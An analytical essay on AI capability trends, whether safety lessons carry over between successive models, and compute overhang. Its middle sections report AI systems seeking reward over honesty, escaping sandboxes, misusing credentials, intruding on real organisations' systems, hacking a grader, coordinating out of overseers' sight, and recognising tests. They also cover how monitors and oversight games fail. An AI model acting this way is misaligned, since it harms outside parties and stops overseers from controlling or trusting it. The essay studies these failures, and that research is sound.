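Since 2023, average scores across many tests have risen more steadily than loss has fallen, but their pace has changed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results that had not been used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models had made a "one-off jump" and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

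The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also warns that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement may therefore be weak evidence about abilities that are harder to check.

An industry-wide record can also look smoother than the progress of any one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the index by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, about a year after the industry record sped up. Because OpenAI set the records first and Anthropic later, the best available score kept rising at about the same rate after 2024. Measuring how large a step a particular company has taken requires comparing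 that company's own models.

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or about tenfold growth a year.

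The earlier arithmetic shows how steady improvement could produce such a curve. If a task is a chain of steps and one error ruins it, a model with a 1 percent error rate per step completes a chain of about 69 steps half the time. At 0.5 percent, it completes a chain of about 138 steps half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each month, task length grows exponentially.

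Statisticians trust the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

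Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement within the 2-to-30-minute range could therefore look like a large leap.

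Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A developer who wanted to use task length to limit the size of each step would have the least certain measurements for the newest models, which matter most.

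### Announced leaps and measured ones

Companies often describe a new model as a leap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, one point more than the score Lorica gives for o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o, which scores 127, as the model most people used in ChatGPT, so the gain was much larger for those users, at 23 points, than for OpenAI's researchers.

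A model that is a large step forward should lead its competitors for a long time. By that test, GPT-4 is the best candidate for a large step. Epoch AI found that it led the index for about a year after March 2023, and that no other model has led for much more than three months. However, shorter leads do not prove that steps have become smaller, because rivals may be catching up faster.

Of the 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos is plausibly a jump in capability, since dprkay's reading of METR's data fits one at that point. Anthropic charged about five times as much for it as for earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger. If so, the jump would reflect a large step in scale, with capability following scale much as before. A developer can avoid such a step by building an intermediate model, but can't plan in the same way around a jump that comes from an unexpected discovery.

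### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology provides some evidence on how often unexpected jumps occur. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In computer chess, the record rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than ten years seemed to be rare on measures that people cared about, and AI Impacts had verified only about five when it wrote the page.

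Its later, fuller investigation found more jumps. Ten events, including the first atomic bombs, were each worth over a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. Because the researchers looked for jumps and followed up suggestions, these counts do not show how often jumps occur. They do show that very large jumps are uncommon but happen, sometimes in very important technologies.

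AI Impacts also considered reasons why advanced AI might be an exception and found none convincing. One is that a developer can immediately copy a finished system onto a huge number of computers. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply depends on the previous system already being in wide use, so it is weaker for a model that a company has developed privately through several generations.

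Another argument for sudden jumps is that an AI's skills are uneven. An AI has to be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace the person who does it, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. Replacing the person could therefore suddenly improve those parts of the work. AI Impacts answers that people usually adopt a technology for part of a job first, which makes the improvement more gradual.

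OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining is fast but not extraordinary by AI Impacts' measure. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 equals about seven years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, but it was spread across several models, and no single release came close to a ten-year jump. However, the measure weights every unit of loss equally, even though a model that predicts code slightly better may be the first that can do something new.

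### What a developer can foresee

When OpenAI published its record, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability is the weakest point in the case for smooth progress. Developers can forecast loss closely before training starts, as long as the recipe stays the same, and can predict an average over many tests fairly well. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, and the incidents that alarm safety researchers usually involve particular abilities, such as finding a weakness in a sandbox.

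Smaller steps help because a slightly better model will usually have fewer new abilities for its developer to discover. Those abilities may still be harmful, and developers need tests sensitive enough to detect partial success. For example, a developer who checks only whether a model succeeds in at least 50 percent of its attempts at a dangerous task would miss the warning in a 4 percent success rate.

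The pace of progress is even less predictable, because scaling laws don't predict how quickly a company will add compute or find better methods. At OpenAI's rate before February 2026, loss would have taken nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the edge of the range where the company expects further transformative abilities. At the rate since then, the same fall takes less than five months.

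## Whether safety lessons carry over from one model to the next

Even if developers could perfectly forecast a new model's abilities, they would not know how the model would use them or whether the safeguards that worked on the last model would still work. The case for small steps depends on some of what developers learn about these questions carrying over from one model to the next. Otherwise they would have to start over with each model, however little it differs from the last. Researchers have tested whether such lessons carry over by having weaker models supervise stronger ones and by comparing successive models from the same company.

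### Supervision across a capability gap

In 2023 a team at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With a training method that let GPT-4's confident predictions override conflicting labels, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than the model that supplied the labels, but worse than GPT-4 could have done with correct ones. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

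Neither model in those experiments was trying to deceive the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case, in which the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer. They had language models play four games against each other and rated each side with Elo scores, a system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

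G is the overseer's score at the game and H is its opponent's. Equal scores give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a general score, which comes from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues measured how quickly skill at each game rises with that general score. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed against a model with a general score 400 points higher, even with the best choice of intermediate models to help:

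| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

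A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. The overseer usually loses the other games, and the predicted rates fall further as the gap widens.

However, the predictions come from fitted lines, and the games are crude. When the models played Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. The researchers also had to instruct the models to deceive, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

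### A chain of smaller gaps

Supporters of small steps would not ask a weak model to supervise a much stronger one. They would have it supervise a slightly stronger model, which would supervise the next once people trusted it. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain helps, on the assumption that every link has to hold. If general ability helps both sides equally, their equations reduce to

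success = [1/(1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))]ⁿ

D is the whole gap in general scores and n is the number of links. The overseer's head start, b, is its lead at the game when both sides are equally capable. The table uses a gap of 1,200 points and invented head starts:

| Overseer's head start | One link | Three links | Six links | Twelve links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
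| 400 points | 1% | 13% | 19% | 14% |
| 800 points | 9% | 75% | 83% | 81% |

With a large enough head start, six links turn a task that would almost certainly fail into one that usually succeeds. A chain lowers the chance of success if there is no head start, because an overseer has at best an even chance against an equally capable model and must win at every link. Even a helpful chain can have too many links, because each one adds some risk however close the two models are, such as the risk of misconfiguring a sandbox in the earlier calculation.

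Under the formula, therefore, the benefit of small steps depends on the kind of supervision. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, which gives the overseer an advantage. Spotting a well-hidden flaw in a large program may be harder than planting it. The links in a real chain are also unlikely to be independent. If one model misses a fault, a similar successor may miss it too, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence could make the errors larger or smaller.

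### Reward-seeking within one training run

Overseers also train models by scoring their work. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has been taught about its grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used versions of o3 without safety training, which OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's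 leaders prefer honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour differed, the more the model was influenced by what the documents said the grader rewards.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
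|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on who was grading it, but a developer could easily mistake this change for an improvement. On a test where the model believed that the grader wanted honesty, the late version broke 9 percent of its promises, down from 24 percent.

The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the supposed preferences were harmless, such as the style of quotation marks. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit, because pleasing the grader works in almost any training task. They also warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders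 punish.

This evidence comes from a single run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. It is still relevant to small steps, because these were stages of one model in one continuous process, with no new design or sudden leap between them. Because the change was gradual, a developer who applied this method at every stage could watch the problem grow, while one who relied on ordinary test scores could miss it whatever the size of the steps.

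### How behaviour changed between Claude models

Behaviour can also improve quickly, as it has in Anthropic's recent models. The company tests each model in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the method. The model receives a routine task. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help it finish, but the model isn't authorised to get it.

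*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The fall from 39 percent is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 probably is chance. Siren covers about 1,700 scenarios (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*), so 0.2 percentage points is only three or four scenarios.

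Siren also has a stricter count, which includes only cases where the model had no reasonable grounds to think it was allowed to use what it found. By that count, the rate was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for the 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. These newer models had mostly learned not to misuse what they found, but they still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

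Anthropic doesn't fully know why its models improved, though it thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Without an explanation for an improvement, a developer can't be sure of repeating it in a larger model.

The results for safeguards are more encouraging. Anthropic told its models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could not touch, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent across models. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. So the same safeguards worked on the worst-behaved model and on its better-behaved successors. But Anthropic used Siren to tune the automatic check, so the check's performance on that test probably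 overstates how well it works.

### A failure that earlier models did not predict

Mythos 5 had looked safe in pre-release tests. Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. It also achieved the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. But the company noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task.

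In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also found four incidents in its own records in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet.

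Anthropic investigated three of the four in depth and identified two faults. The models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. The company had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Experience with those models had therefore shown what kind of failure to expect but not how serious it could become. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of this severity. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

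In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that the tendency to dismiss inconvenient evidence had generally declined across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it on a test the models had not trained on. Unlike reward-seeking in o3, this tendency did not grow during reinforcement learning.

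Even if a company releases models in small steps, it can't learn from a failure it hasn't found. Anthropic learned some lessons late because nobody had looked for the failures. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after later models had made similar intrusions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

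One of Anthropic's monitors failed in the same way as Engels and colleagues' overseers. It read the model's reasoning after the event and accepted that the targets were simulated, so it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Monitors that check actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Watching what a model does may give developers more lasting protection than judging its explanations.

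Companies already rely on lessons from earlier models when they decide whether a new one is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier Claude models as one reason to think that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the latest ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

### Tests that a model recognises

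Comparing successive models works only if each behaves in tests much as it does in ordinary use, which is becoming harder to assume. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's own figures. The company looked inside its models during behavioural audits for signs that they treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. It found such signs in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model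 look better or worse.

In a worst case, a model might suspect it is being tested in 96 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, and behave perfectly whenever it is suspicious. If it misbehaved in 1 percent of all tests, that would be a quarter of the tests it didn't recognise. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 22 percent of real tasks. There is no evidence that any Claude model behaves so differently in tests and in real use, but a low failure rate in tests cannot rule it out.

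A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the actions did no real harm. Mythos 5's behavior was more worrying. When Anthropic edited the original record to make the environment look more real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but continued. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous.

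When failure rates fall while models become more aware of being tested, as happened between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, developers cannot assume that better behaviour explains the whole fall. They can reduce the problem by changing what a model believes through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, instead of giving it a scenario that it may recognise as a test. They can also monitor real use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

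### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident was separate from, and more serious than, the one in which a long-running model posted its work on GitHub. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI paused some training in response.

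Amodei takes the incident as a warning because the same behaviour could do more harm in a stronger system. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

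He assumes that misalignment stays about the same while capability grows. The sandbox tests show that misalignment can fall instead, since the rate at which Claude models used things outside the sandbox dropped about twelvefold in a few months. But if the possible damage from each failure grew more than twelvefold over the same period, the expected damage would still rise. The models would also be doing more work, which creates more chances to fail.

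The attempt to hack the grader is an extreme form of what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, an earlier model. They had warned that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize control of the process that rewards it. In that sense, their research had identified the danger, but it had not given OpenAI a way to prevent it.

*The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Again, the developer had warning signs it could have learned from but had not noticed them.

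Safety lessons can pass between companies as well as between models, but only if companies publish their failures. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, and nine days after the announcement Anthropic reported its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported evidence that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

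### What more time would buy

Amodei thinks calls in 2023 to slow AI development made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

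He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The public would also have more time to decide how people should use the technology.

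Recent evidence partly supports this. Reward-seeking, recklessness and attempts to escape a sandbox are now common enough to measure, and Anthropic has reduced some of them within months. Nobody could have tested a remedy for sandbox escapes on a model that couldn't escape.

However, the comparison with bacteria also weakens Amodei's argument. If developers learned so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 from today's. His argument requires a level of ability above which the important faults become visible and stay similar. That is plausible for faults that only require a model to plan, use tools and understand its grader, because current models can do all three. It is less plausible for faults that appear only when a model can overpower the people correcting it, which is the problem of the first critical try.

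Extra time is also more useful if developers can keep the systems they study roughly the same. Companies now use AI to change how they build AI, and according to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely. If the training method changes with every model, a year of research on one method may not apply to the next.

### Predicting a model's failures in advance

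Developers could test directly whether safety lessons carry over. Before anyone examines a new model, researchers who have studied its predecessor would list the faults they expect, estimate how often each will occur and within what range, and give this forecast to an outside organisation. Testers who had not seen the forecast would then examine the model, and the outside organisation would compare their findings with the forecast.

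The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that each failure rate stays the same. For sandbox use, that assumption would have been almost exactly right from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, where the rate went from 3.3 to 3.1 percent. From Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5, it would have been wrong by almost 36 points, because the rate fell from 39 to 3.3 percent. Anthropic's models improved in that case, but an unexpected rise of the same size would be dangerous.

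Researchers could study the effect of step size by repeating the forecast across different gaps. They could use one saved stage of a training run to predict the next stage, then one several stages later, and then the next generation of model. The results would give a rough idea of the exponent in the earlier risk calculation, and so of whether smaller steps reduce the total risk.

Safeguards need a similar test. A developer would apply the monitors and sandbox rules it built for one model, unchanged, to its successor and record what gets past them. Both tests should include monitored real use, because a model that recognises tests could make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

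Even a long record of success would leave some doubt about rare and serious failures, as it did with the space shuttle's early flights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a similar doubt about Anthropic's biology tests, on which each model scores a little higher than the last. He expects some model to eventually bring a step change and is not convinced that these tests will catch it in advance.

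## Whether the size of scaling steps matters when computing power is abundant

A developer worried about a sudden jump in capability can limit how much training compute increases from one model to the next. But if the company has spare chips, it can drop that limit at any time, and the more spare chips it has, the larger the next step can be. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Some argue that developers should increase scale steadily as hardware arrives, because holding back only leads to a leap later. Others argue that plentiful computing power removes the last physical obstacle to a leap, so only a rule can keep steps small.

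### Room to train and room to run

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how far leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and nobody stopped them, mainly by training with more compute. In this sense, a developer able to train its next model with 100 times the compute of its last has a 100-fold overhang.

An older meaning of "overhang" concerns running a model. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has developed the software. Once one such system exists, many probably will.

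Training a model itself creates some of this spare computing power. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. The chips that trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens could therefore generate up to 4.2 trillion tokens in the same length of time. If training took three months, that would be about 540,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 15,000 copies each writing 35 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. With small training steps, the number of copies can still jump suddenly, but each new set is only slightly more capable than the last.

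### The argument for using chips as they arrive

Altman gave the best-known version of the overhang argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and be followed by a slow takeoff. He thought an early start would make it easier for companies to coordinate and would leave "less of a compute overhang".

Supporters of this view claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, even though a later one would be safer because it would leave more years to prepare. Nobody can suddenly build a much bigger model while the best ones already need a large share of the available chips, but somebody could once chips are cheap and common. By then, there might also be more companies to persuade, in more countries, and outsiders would find it harder to tell who was training a large model.

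The argument also depends on time being more valuable shortly before AGI than earlier. Safety researchers can experiment on strong systems only once those systems exist. Governments usually regulate in response to something they can see, and the public adapts to what it uses. A developer might therefore accept reaching AGI some years earlier in exchange for a longer period with systems just below it.

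Suppose that better chips and better methods contribute equally to progress, and that a six-month halt stops work on methods but not on chips. When the halt ends, developers can immediately use six months of improvement in chips, which is equal to three months of ordinary progress. The world has gained six months at today's level and lost three months at the levels just above it. The halt is then a net loss if a month with the stronger systems is worth more than two months with today's.

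This reasoning favoured speed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but it favours slowing down once there are models worth studying. Amodei thinks such models now exist. Altman has suggested eventually limiting the growth of training compute, which is consistent with slowing down at that stage.

### A three-year freeze

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If governments froze the size of training runs for three years while available compute kept growing at that rate, there would be about 16 times as much by the end (2.5³ ≈ 15.6), and a developer could use the whole increase in its next model. For a model like Chinchilla, the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that this would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.85, removing in one step about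 a third of the loss that scaling could eliminate.

A rule could release the same increase as two fourfold steps, with a stop at a loss of about 1.89 to test the intermediate model. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, however, so the backlog might last longer than two steps. The table shows training compute as a multiple of its level when the freeze began:

| Years since the freeze began | Compute available | Freeze, then no limit | Freeze, then one fourfold step a year |
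|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 39 | 39 | 16 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| 6 | 244 | 244 | 244 |

One fourfold step a year would clear the backlog in three years. One every six months would clear it in one year but leave half as much time to study each model.

The example shows that an overhang depends heavily on how a limit ends. AI Impacts concludes that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if both the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress can catch up with where it would have been. It recommends planning the end in advance, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually or with safety audits of training runs.

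A government that limits scaling may not control how the limit ends. A court could strike it down, or a legislature could repeal it in a panic about a foreign rival. Either would let developers use the whole backlog of computing power at once. A limit in one country also doesn't stop developers elsewhere from using their own chips.

### Whether developers would catch up

The 16-fold figure is an upper limit if hardware grows as assumed. Let c be the share of the missed growth that developers can recover immediately:

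jump in training compute = 2.5^(3c)

With c = 1 the jump is about 16-fold, with c = ½ it is about fourfold, and with c = 0 developers resume at the old rate. AI Impacts thinks c is somewhere between 0 and 1 but doesn't know where. One way it approaches the question is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute accounts for most of the capability and developers could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need what the field learned in the years between.

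There are reasons to expect c to be well below 1. A developer learns from each large run how to carry out the next. Better models also bring in revenue, attract staff and help with research, and a company that couldn't build them would lose some of these benefits. The help with research was minor until recently, but METR's findings at Anthropic indicate that it is now important. Researchers could still use their existing models during a freeze on training runs.

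Several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies contain no clear case of a leap after a halt. The land speed record comes closest. The war stopped attempts in 1939, while engineers went on to develop the jet engine for aircraft. In 1963 a car with a jet engine took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables also stalled and then caught up, but nobody had held the engineers back. It stalled because the next design needed three changes to work at the same time.

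Temporary bans also tend to have lasting effects. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. A ban can also drive away investors and students, who may not return when it ends.

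This history is a reason not to assume a leap by default, but it isn't strong evidence against one. A fair comparison would be a technology that something outside halted while its most important input kept improving, and AI Impacts doubts that a great example exists.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom since ChatGPT was the release of an overhang. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Most office work and vast amounts of text were already on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, an average of nearly fivefold a year. This growth took more than four years because companies had to make and install the chips. Chips already sitting in data centres could be used without that delay.

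### What a freeze would do to the supply of chips

The frozen-training example also assumes that the freeze doesn't affect chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a given budget buys 2.2 times as much computing power after three years. The remaining growth, about sevenfold, would have to come from higher spending, which investors might not fund if developers couldn't train larger models.

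Some estimates of the leap that could follow a freeze assume that chipmakers, researchers and investors carry on as before. If chips and methods each improve fourfold a year and developers double their budgets every year, a three-year freeze would make possible a leap of about 32,000-fold (64 × 64 × 8). The fourfold figure for chips is far above Epoch AI's.

But a freeze on training alone would leave most of the demand for chips in place. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even within research, most computing power goes to experiments, synthetic training text and models that are never released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). A freeze that covered only final runs would therefore lead to a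 larger leap when it ended than a freeze that also discouraged people from making and buying chips.

### Objections to racing ahead

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang argument. They call racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to solving alignment. They also doubt that it would keep change gradual. An AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run might soon find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster systems could follow. If training takes all the computing power instead, that power can run many copies of the AI once training ends.

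Their main objection to the overhang argument is that building more AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make an AI care about what its designers want. This doesn't fully answer the best version of the argument, because developers have learned to reduce some faults by studying strong models. It is a good reply to a company that cites the argument to justify moving fast and then uses the extra time to build the next model. Avoiding an overhang improves safety only if somebody uses the longer takeoff for safety work.

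Critics also point to OpenAI's own conduct. In early 2024, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argues that the plan contradicted his case for moving early. Its author later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

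OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. But a larger supply of chips still speeds up the takeoff, which starting early was meant to slow. It also leaves more hardware available if somebody discovers a much better method. The critics have shown that OpenAI did not act on Altman's argument, but the argument could still be sound.

### Scarcity in 2026

Both claims about overhang assume that computing power is abundant, which most buyers in 2026 would dispute. Second Thoughts reported in May that demand was growing faster than supply, mainly because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. Providers were tightening usage limits, and rental prices for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips were rising sharply after years of decline.

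Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes large models with small ones. In November Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If demand is still growing tenfold a year, it is still outpacing capacity, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier estimate.

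A shortage of this kind leaves few chips idle, but the leading developers have not necessarily reached a physical limit, because others own much of the world's AI hardware. Five leading developers together probably had less than half of it at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had around 10 to 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. A company with enough money can outbid the others for computing power. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, slightly more than the backlog from the three-year freeze.

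The largest users of computing power cannot keep increasing their share of the world's supply indefinitely. In an Epoch AI scenario, the two largest users start with 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow barely faster than the industry, which already spends close to $1 trillion a year.

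### Construction times as a brake

Construction also takes longer as the amounts rise. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
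| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
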